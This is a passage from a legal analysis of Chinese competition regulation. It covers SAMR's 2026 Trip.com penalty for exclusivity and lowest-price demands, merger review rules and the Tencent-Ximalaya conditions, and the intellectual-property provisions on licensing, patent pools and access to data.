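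Article 21, the technical-means clause, covers the abuses in Articles 14 to 20, including those that SAMR identifies under the catch-all. The equivalent clause in the draft covered only the specific abuses, from unfair pricing to unequal treatment.

Lawyers have not treated this change as important. HSF Kramer presents Article 21 as a sign that SAMR was still focused on the digital sector. Even on the Wolters Kluwer post's broader reading, SAMR could use the clause against self-preferencing only after establishing an abuse under another article. A platform could argue that SAMR considered an express ban and decided against it. This argument has only a little force, because a catch-all is meant to cover conduct that the other articles do not list.

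### The Trip.com penalty

On 25 July 2026, SAMR penalised Trip.com, which operates the Ctrip booking site, for abusing its dominance in online hotel booking services in China. Slaughter and May's *A costly trip* (2026) reports that the company held more than half of this market from 2020 to 2025, by both transaction value and revenue. SAMR also found that Trip.com's ticketing and holiday businesses brought traffic to its hotel service. The law firm thinks these businesses supported the finding of dominance but did not create it, which seems right given the market shares.

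Trip.com sorted hotels into three tiers with different requirements. "Special" hotels received the most traffic and had to sell all their online rooms through Trip.com. The contracts did not use the word "exclusive". According to *反垄断亮剑！携程被罚没51亿余元，首破“全网最低价”潜规则* (2026), a report on the decision by the Beijing newspaper 新京报, account managers gave the instruction orally, and more than 90% of these hotels complied. Those that listed rooms elsewhere could lose traffic or their "special" label.

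Hotels in the other tiers could use rival platforms but had to give Trip.com the lowest price on the internet. "Gold" hotels had to be at least 20 yuan or 5% cheaper on Trip.com, while unlabelled hotels could not charge more there than elsewhere. Trip.com used software to compare prices and a "price-adjustment assistant" to lower them. It also cut the traffic of hotels that did not comply and took money from their deposits. Hotels told 新京报 that the assistant changed prices without their approval and only ever lowered them. One said its holiday rate fell from 480 yuan to 130.

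A competition authority may punish a dominant platform for demanding the lowest price because the demand harms rival platforms. Suppose a hotel wants to keep 360 yuan per room. It can charge 400 yuan on a platform that takes a 10% commission, but needs 450 yuan on one that takes 20%. If the platform with the higher commission is dominant and insists on the lowest price, the hotel can charge 400 yuan on the other platform only if it charges the same on the dominant one, where it would keep just 320 yuan. It will probably charge 450 yuan on both, and the rival platform will gain nothing from its lower commission. Jiao Haitao, a law professor quoted in China Daily's *Trip.com hit with massive fine, penalty* (2026), makes the same argument.

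Trip.com argued that its demands benefited consumers and stopped hotels from free-riding on its marketing by finding guests through Trip.com and then offering them lower prices elsewhere. SAMR rejected both arguments and said that short-term prices were not the only measure of consumer welfare. The free-riding argument might support a demand for equal prices, but it is harder to see why it would justify a price 5% below everyone else's.

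Slaughter and May reports that SAMR officials examined algorithmic code and more than 10,000 gigabytes of data, and consulted outside experts, instead of relying on the company's description of its tools.

### Which articles SAMR applied

The violations were ordinary ones under the AML. SAMR found breaches of items 4 (exclusive dealing) and 5 (tying and unreasonable terms) of Article 22, according to Trip.com's filing with the US Securities and Exchange Commission, as reported by the travel news site PhocusWire (2026). Trip.com's Hong Kong filing cites the same provisions. SAMR set the sanctions under Articles 57 and 59 of the AML, according to 新京报.

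These accounts do not list Article 21 of the Dominance Provisions among the violations. Xinhua's Chinese-language report mentions the statutory ban on using data and algorithms to abuse dominance, but only as background. The decision is therefore weak evidence that the technical-means clause has changed the outcome of cases. Trip.com's software helped show how the company enforced its demands, but items 4 and 5 would still have applied if staff had enforced them by telephone.

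The more detailed wording elsewhere in the Dominance Provisions fits the Trip.com case better. Article 17 treats both penalties and incentives as means of imposing exclusivity, and Trip.com used both. Article 18 does not specifically mention lowest-price demands, but SAMR had classed them as unreasonable terms in its compliance guidelines, published a month after it opened the investigation.

### Sanctions and remedies

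SAMR fined Trip.com 3.521 billion yuan and confiscated 1.658 billion yuan in unlawful gains. *China hits Trip.com with US$765 million antitrust penalty* (Chen, 2026) reports that the fine was 7.5% of the company's 2025 domestic sales of 46.958 billion yuan. SAMR also ordered the company to end the violations and return about 122.78 million yuan that it had taken from hotels' deposits.

| Company | Conduct | Fine | Share of domestic sales | Gains confiscated |
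|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (2021) | Exclusivity | 18.2 billion yuan | 4% | None |
| Meituan (2021) | Exclusivity | 3.44 billion yuan | 3% | None |
| Trip.com (2026) | Exclusivity and lowest-price demands | 3.521 billion yuan | 7.5% | 1.658 billion yuan |

The confiscated sum was Trip.com's commission on bookings for which it had lowered the hotel's price. Slaughter and May notes that this method is debatable because some guests would have booked anyway. SAMR confiscated nothing for the exclusivity because it could not work out which extra bookings had resulted from it. The same difficulty arose in the Alibaba and Meituan cases, where the exclusivity terms were more explicit than Trip.com's.

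Trip.com accepted the decision and announced 19 corrective measures, according to Xinhua's *Antitrust penalty on travel giant underscores China's push for healthier platform economy* (2026). It promised to end both demands, rewrite its hotel agreements, and remove the price-adjustment tools and the related system for allocating traffic. It may still face claims for damages. An association of guesthouses in Yunnan province has said it plans to sue Trip.com. In December 2023, the online retailer JD.com recovered 1 billion yuan from Alibaba after SAMR's decision against Alibaba.

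SAMR sometimes obtains similar changes without announcing a fine. In July 2026, Wang Shizhong of SAMR described changes that the freight platform Huolala, known abroad as Lalamove, had made under the agency's supervision. 新京报 reports that Huolala stopped using algorithms to push down freight rates and dropped its rules on exclusive vehicle stickers. It also cut its average commission from about 11% to 9%, which SAMR expects to save drivers more than 1.3 billion yuan a year, and refunded 120 million yuan in unreasonable fees. The case is less useful as a guide for other platforms because Wang's account leaves out which abuse SAMR suspected and whether it had found Huolala dominant.

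### Ranking and pricing rules for all platforms

SAMR's guidelines list demotion in search results among the penalties that can enforce exclusivity or tying, and extra traffic among the incentives. They also advise platforms to check their ranking systems for discriminatory design, and to combine technical checks with human review so that they can explain how the systems work. None of the guidelines' eight examples of risky conduct involves a platform that ranks its own products first.

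The National Development and Reform Commission, China's economic planning agency, issued the platform pricing rules with SAMR and the internet regulator on 20 December 2025, and they took effect on 10 April 2026. The rules forbid platforms from imposing lowest-price demands or automatic price matching on merchants by restricting their traffic, lowering their ranking, raising their fees or removing them. The rules apply whether or not a platform is dominant, so a small booking site that copied Trip.com's methods could break them.

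Fan and Ouyang (2025) report in *New rules aim for platforms' healthy growth* that the rules require platforms to disclose more about dynamic and differentiated pricing. The head of one research institute told them that the rules strictly prohibit algorithms that set different prices according to users' characteristics. Zhu, in *China Brings Out New Measures to Regulate Price Competition Among Internet Platforms*, also lists price discrimination among the banned practices. But a duty to disclose differentiated pricing would make little sense if every form of it were illegal. The rules probably allow a platform to vary its prices for reasons such as demand or a published promotion, but forbid it to charge a customer more because its software has detected that the customer does not compare prices.

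Penalties under these rules are much smaller than under the AML. The maximum fine under the E-commerce Law for serious restrictions on merchants is 2 million yuan, according to Slaughter and May. Trip.com's fine under the AML was more than 1,700 times that amount.

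## Data and technology in merger review and intellectual property

Neither the Merger Provisions nor the IP Provisions have a technical-means clause. The Merger Provisions allow SAMR to consider data when it assesses a deal, and they list changes to algorithms and platform rules among the possible remedies. The IP Provisions do not mention data, algorithms or platforms.

| Subject | Merger Provisions | IP Provisions |
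|---|---|---|
| Data | Assessment and remedies (Articles 33, 34 and 40) | Not mentioned |
| Algorithms | Remedies (Article 40) | Not mentioned |
| Platform rules | Remedies (Article 40) | Not mentioned |
| Technology | Assessment and remedies (Articles 33, 34 and 40) | Throughout, mostly as something companies license |
| Technical-means clause | None | None |

The lack of a clause banning the use of algorithms to merge makes little difference to merger review. Companies merge by buying shares or assets or by signing contracts, so such a ban would apply to almost no deals.

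### Which deals SAMR reviews

Companies must notify SAMR before they carry out a deal if their turnover in the previous year exceeded thresholds that the State Council raised in January 2024. At least two parties must each have had turnover of more than 800 million yuan in China, and all the parties together must have had more than 12 billion yuan worldwide or 4 billion yuan in China. The earlier thresholds were 400 million, 10 billion and 2 billion yuan respectively, according to Han Kun's *反垄断领域 2024年度盘点* (2025), which says the increase eased the overall burden on companies.

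Turnover is a poor guide to how important a deal is for data. If a navigation company with turnover of 30 billion yuan bought a start-up with ten years of traffic records but turnover of only 50 million yuan, the companies would not have to notify the regulator. A draft of the new notification thresholds included a separate test for companies with turnover above 100 billion yuan, but the State Council left it out.

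Under Article 8 of the Merger Provisions, SAMR can call in a deal below the notification thresholds, by demanding in writing that the companies notify it, where there is evidence that the deal restricts or may restrict competition. If the companies have not yet carried out the deal, they must wait for approval. If they have, they must notify within 120 days and take steps to reduce the harm, such as suspending the integration of their businesses. Article 8 sets no deadline for calling in a completed deal, so a worried buyer may prefer to notify voluntarily under Article 18. Rivals and customers can also send SAMR evidence about a deal.

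The same article lists signs that companies have begun to carry out a deal, including exchanging sensitive information. Once SAMR had called in the traffic-data deal, the navigation company would therefore take a risk if it collected the start-up's customer records before approval, even if no shares had changed hands.

SAMR first imposed conditions on a deal below the filing thresholds in September 2023, when the drug company Simcere sought to buy its customer Tobishi. Slaughter and May reports that Simcere was the only company able to sell the ingredient batroxobin in China and that Tobishi was the only Chinese producer of the injection made from it. Simcere had been developing its own injection, so the purchase threatened to remove a likely competitor. A large platform buying a small future rival would raise the same problem, although this deal did not involve data. In February 2026, Slaughter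 and May wrote that SAMR had become markedly more likely to call in deals in sensitive sectors.

### Stopping the review clock

After accepting a complete notification, SAMR has 30 days for a first review and 90 days for a further review, which it can extend by up to 60 days. Articles 24 to 26 let it pause these periods if the companies have failed to supply documents that the review cannot continue without, or if important new facts need checking. It can also pause them while it evaluates conditions that the companies have offered, but only if they request a pause and SAMR agrees that it is necessary.

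The regulation does not limit how long a pause can last. Because the companies must request the third kind of pause, they have a little control over it, but not much. SAMR must block a harmful deal if the companies do not offer effective conditions in time, so they will usually prefer a delay to a refusal.

### How data and technology affect the assessment

When SAMR assesses the merging companies' market power, Article 33 lets it consider their ability to control and process data, along with their market shares, finances and technical resources. Article 34 lets it consider whether they could use control of data, key technology or sales channels to keep others out of the market. SAMR can also examine how the deal would affect the companies' ability and incentive to innovate.

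In the navigation example, much would depend on whether a rival could assemble similar traffic records. If taxi fleets sold equally good records to anyone, the purchase would add little to the buyer's power. SAMR would have a stronger argument that the deal raised a barrier to entry if a rival would need ten years to collect such records. Even then, SAMR would need to show how the data would affect competition, because the regulation contains no presumption against buyers with large datasets.

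Under Article 32, SAMR can also consider whether the merged company would have the ability and incentive to use its power in one market to restrict competition in a neighbouring one. For instance, the navigation company might stop selling the start-up's traffic records to delivery apps that compete with its own.

### Selling data and changing algorithms

Under Article 40, companies can offer remedies for a merger, such as selling assets, including data and intellectual property. They can also promise to change their algorithms or platform rules, open a platform or network to others, license key technology or end exclusive agreements. Other possible remedies are keeping products compatible and not reducing their interoperability.

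Selling data is harder to arrange than selling a factory because the seller can keep a copy. The buyer may also be unable to use the data without the engineers who maintain it. Article 40 partly addresses this by generally requiring a business sold as a remedy to include everything it needs to compete, such as key staff and customer contracts. A copy of data such as traffic records would probably not be enough on its own.

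Merger conditions about algorithms need supervision for as long as they apply, because a company can change its software every week. SAMR can supervise them itself or use a trustee, whom the company pays but SAMR approves. The trustee must be independent and have the relevant expertise. SAMR can change or lift the conditions if the market changes.

SAMR rarely imposes any of these remedies. It completed 298 merger reviews in the first half of 2026, blocking one deal and imposing conditions on two, according to 第一财经's *市场监管总局：上半年累计审结经营者集中案件298起* (2026). Slaughter and May's review of the previous year found that conditions mostly protected supply chains, access to markets and customers' existing terms.

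### Tencent's purchase of Ximalaya

One of the two conditional approvals let Tencent buy Ximalaya, China's largest online audio platform, through its subsidiary Tencent Music. Asia IP's *China conditionally approves online-audio merger, bans exclusive licensing* (2026) puts Ximalaya's 2023 revenue at 6.16 billion yuan, far above the notification threshold for a single party. Tencent agreed to pay US$1.26 billion in cash, plus shares.

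SAMR found that Ximalaya had 40% to 50% of the online audio market in 2024 and Tencent had up to 10%. It calculated that the merger would raise the Herfindahl-Hirschman Index, a measure of concentration that adds up the squares of all companies' market shares, by 718 points, from 2,811 to 3,529. A merger raises the index by twice the product of the two companies' shares, so if Ximalaya had 45%, Tencent had about 8%. This is consistent with a statement by SAMR's spokesperson, Wang Qiuping, reported by the technology news site 快科技 in June 2026, that the combined share exceeded 50%.

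Beyond the overlap in audio, SAMR was concerned about exclusive rights to recordings. Ximalaya already held them for some popular recordings, and SAMR thought the merged company could use its greater bargaining power to demand more exclusive rights, making it harder for new platforms to obtain content. Tencent was also strong in online music, so a carmaker that wanted its music service for dashboards might have to take Ximalaya too, leaving less room for rival audio apps. MLex's *Tencent-Ximalaya decision puts China's smart-car ecosystem concerns in spotlight* (2026) emphasised this part of the decision.

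Tencent and Ximalaya accepted five conditions:

- They may not raise prices for online audio services, lower service levels or impose unreasonable terms without justification.
- They may not reduce the share of free content, or of popular free content, without justification.
- They may not sign exclusive licences with audio copyright owners, and must end existing ones within a set period.
- They may not bundle their audio or music platforms when dealing with carmakers, or hinder carmakers from buying rival products, without justification.
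- They may not stop hosts and creators from joining other audio platforms or distributing their own works there.

The separate reference to popular free content prevents the platform from putting its best-known audiobooks behind a paywall and replacing them with obscure ones. The condition also makes sense given the deal's likely purpose, as Caixin's *Tencent Wins Regulatory Approval to Acquire Audio Platform Ximalaya* (2026) said the acquisition could help Tencent attract more paying users.

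None of the five conditions requires Tencent to sell data, rewrite an algorithm or maintain interoperability. The condition on hosts and creators is closest to the digital wording of Article 40, because it limits the rules the platform can set. The ban on exclusive licences resembles a remedy that predates the Merger Provisions. In July 2021, SAMR ordered Tencent to give up exclusive music rights within 30 days because of an earlier acquisition.

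Wang said that artificial intelligence and new business models had partly reduced the harm from the deal, but that the deal could still affect competition for some time. SAMR had sent 18,000 questionnaires and commissioned an economic analysis from outside experts.

Stopping the clock also added 88 days to the review. SAMR received the notification on 11 June 2025 but did not accept it as complete until 3 September. It stopped the clock on 12 February 2026, about two weeks before the extended review period would have ended, and restarted it on 11 May. Asia IP reports that the decision is also dated 11 May. SAMR probably used the pause to evaluate the conditions, since Wang described several rounds of negotiation over them.

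Tencent completed the purchase within a week. On 22 May it said it had given up its exclusive audio rights, according to Caixin's *Bowing to Regulators, Tencent Gives Up Exclusive Audio Rights* (2026). The other conditions will be harder to check, especially those that allow exceptions for a justified reason.

### Technology markets and licences

Companies can also gain access to technology by licensing it, and the IP Provisions deal mainly with licensing. SAMR can define a market for the products that use a technology or for the technology itself. Under Article 5, a technology market consists of the technology that the intellectual property right covers and similar technologies that compete with it as substitutes. For example, if phone makers could replace one patented method of compressing video with either of two others, all three methods would probably belong to the same market.

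The June 2022 draft also recognised an innovation market, in which companies compete to develop future technologies or products. SAMR dropped this from the final text, though officials must still consider innovation when they define a market. Two laboratories trying to invent a new battery may therefore have no technology market in which to compare their shares. If one bought the other, the Merger Provisions would still allow SAMR to consider the effect on research.

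Owning a patent does not by itself make a company dominant. Under Article 8, officials are to consider how easily licensees could switch to another technology, how much manufacturers depend on the patented one, and whether licensees have bargaining power.

Article 6 prohibits companies from using intellectual property rights to make monopoly agreements, or to organise or help others make them. Whether a licence counts as an agreement between competitors depends mainly on the parties' relationship when they sign it. If a patent owner licenses a manufacturer and only later starts making the same product, the original licence does not count as an agreement between competitors under Article 22 unless the parties change it substantially.

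### The 30% safe harbour

Article 7 protects some vertical agreements (those between companies and their trading partners) if the parties' market shares are low enough. It does not give a figure, but the standard may follow the Anti-Monopoly Commission's guidelines on intellectual property, which set the limit at 30% for each party in any market that the agreement affects. This limit applies to restrictions other than those on resale prices, such as a licence that lets a manufacturer sell only in certain provinces. The earlier IP regulation set such limits itself, including one of 20% for some agreements between competitors.

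The 30% limit is twice the general 15% limit for vertical agreements that do not concern resale prices. A patent owner with 22% of a technology market and a licensee with 18% of a product market would qualify under the 30% limit but not the 15% limit. The wording of the IP Provisions favours the higher limit, because under Article 32 officials turn to the other regulations only on points that the IP Provisions do not cover, and Article 7 covers market-share limits.

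Article 7 can be read against the higher limit, because it says only that the standard "may" follow the guidelines and also refers to limits set by SAMR. SAMR had set no limits when it wrote the article but has since set a general limit of 15%. The higher limit still seems the better reading, because the reference to the guidelines would otherwise have no purpose. Even so, a licensor with a share between 15% and 30% would be wise to keep evidence that its licence does not harm competition.

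### Refusals to license and unfair royalties

Article 10 forbids a dominant company from refusing, without justification, to license its intellectual property on reasonable terms if the refusal restricts competition. Officials must consider three conditions together: rivals must need the intellectual property to compete and have no reasonable substitute, the refusal must harm competition or innovation and hurt consumers or the public interest, and a licence must not cause the owner unreasonable harm. The owner of one of the three video compression methods could probably refuse a licence, since phone makers could use the other two.

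Article 9 forbids a dominant company from charging unfairly high royalties. Officials may consider the cost of developing the technology and the time needed to recover it, how the owner calculates the royalty, comparable past royalties, and any promises the owner has made. If a company charged phone makers 6 yuan per phone after years of charging 2 yuan for its patents, the old price would be strong evidence against it. The company could reply that the early price was a discount to encourage adoption, or that it had since added valuable patents. Development costs alone are a weak guide, because income from successful patents also has to cover failed research.

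### Patent pools and technical standards

In a patent pool, two or more companies license their patents together, so that a manufacturer can sign one contract instead of many. Article 17 allows pools but forbids members from using a pool to exchange sensitive information, such as prices and output, and reach a monopoly agreement. A dominant pool may not charge unfairly high royalties. It also may not, without justification, prevent members from licensing their patents separately, forbid licensees to challenge a patent, or force licensees to pay for expired or unnecessary patents as part of a package.

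A standard-essential patent is one that a company must use for its product to meet a technical standard. For example, a phone maker cannot design around a patent essential to 5G without giving up 5G. Article 18 prohibits competitors from jointly excluding a company from standard-setting, or agreeing not to use a competing standard, without justification.

Article 19 bars dominant patent owners from failing to disclose a patent as the standards body requires, waiting until the standard includes it, and then demanding payment. They must also license on fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory terms, and may not use the threat of a court order to extract an unfair price without first negotiating in good faith.

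SAMR's November 2024 guidelines on standard-essential patents explain what good faith involves. The patent owner should make a clear offer that identifies the patents and explains the royalty, and the manufacturer should respond within a reasonable time. Failing to follow these steps is not in itself a violation, but officials can take it into account. The guidelines also list warning signs of an unfair royalty, such as charging for expired patents or failing to adjust the price as a portfolio changes. They encourage officials to intervene with reminders and meetings before a dispute becomes a formal case.

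### When a dominant company refuses access to data

The IP Provisions apply only when a company exercises an intellectual property right, and in disputes over data it is often unclear whether the company is doing so. For example, the navigation company might be dominant and refuse to give a rival its records of average traffic speeds. Chinese copyright law protects an original selection or arrangement of data, but not the individual facts. If the rival wants only the speeds, copyright is unlikely to be involved, and SAMR would treat the refusal as an ordinary refusal to deal under Article 16 of the Dominance Provisions.

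If the rival instead wants to reproduce an original map database, it needs a copyright licence, and Article 10 of the IP Provisions applies. Secret data are harder to classify. China's Civil Code treats trade secrets as intellectual property, so the company could argue that its unpublished traffic records qualify. The company would have to show that the records were secret, which would be difficult if it displayed the recorded speeds to every driver.

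Similar distinctions apply to a software interface, which lets one program send requests to another. A rival may need a licence to copy the interface's code or use a patented method, but it generally does not need to copy the code just to send requests to the company's servers, so the Dominance Provisions fit that case better.

A company that refuses a rival access has a reason to argue that an intellectual property right is involved, because Article 10 of the IP Provisions, unlike the Dominance Provisions, expressly requires officials to consider harm to competition or innovation and to consumers or the public. Under both regulations, officials consider whether the rival has a workable alternative and how access would affect the owner, and the fines are the same. Where the IP Provisions do not cover a point, Article 32 requires officials to apply the Dominance Provisions, including their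 technical-means clause, so a company cannot escape the rules on data simply by showing that it holds a copyright.
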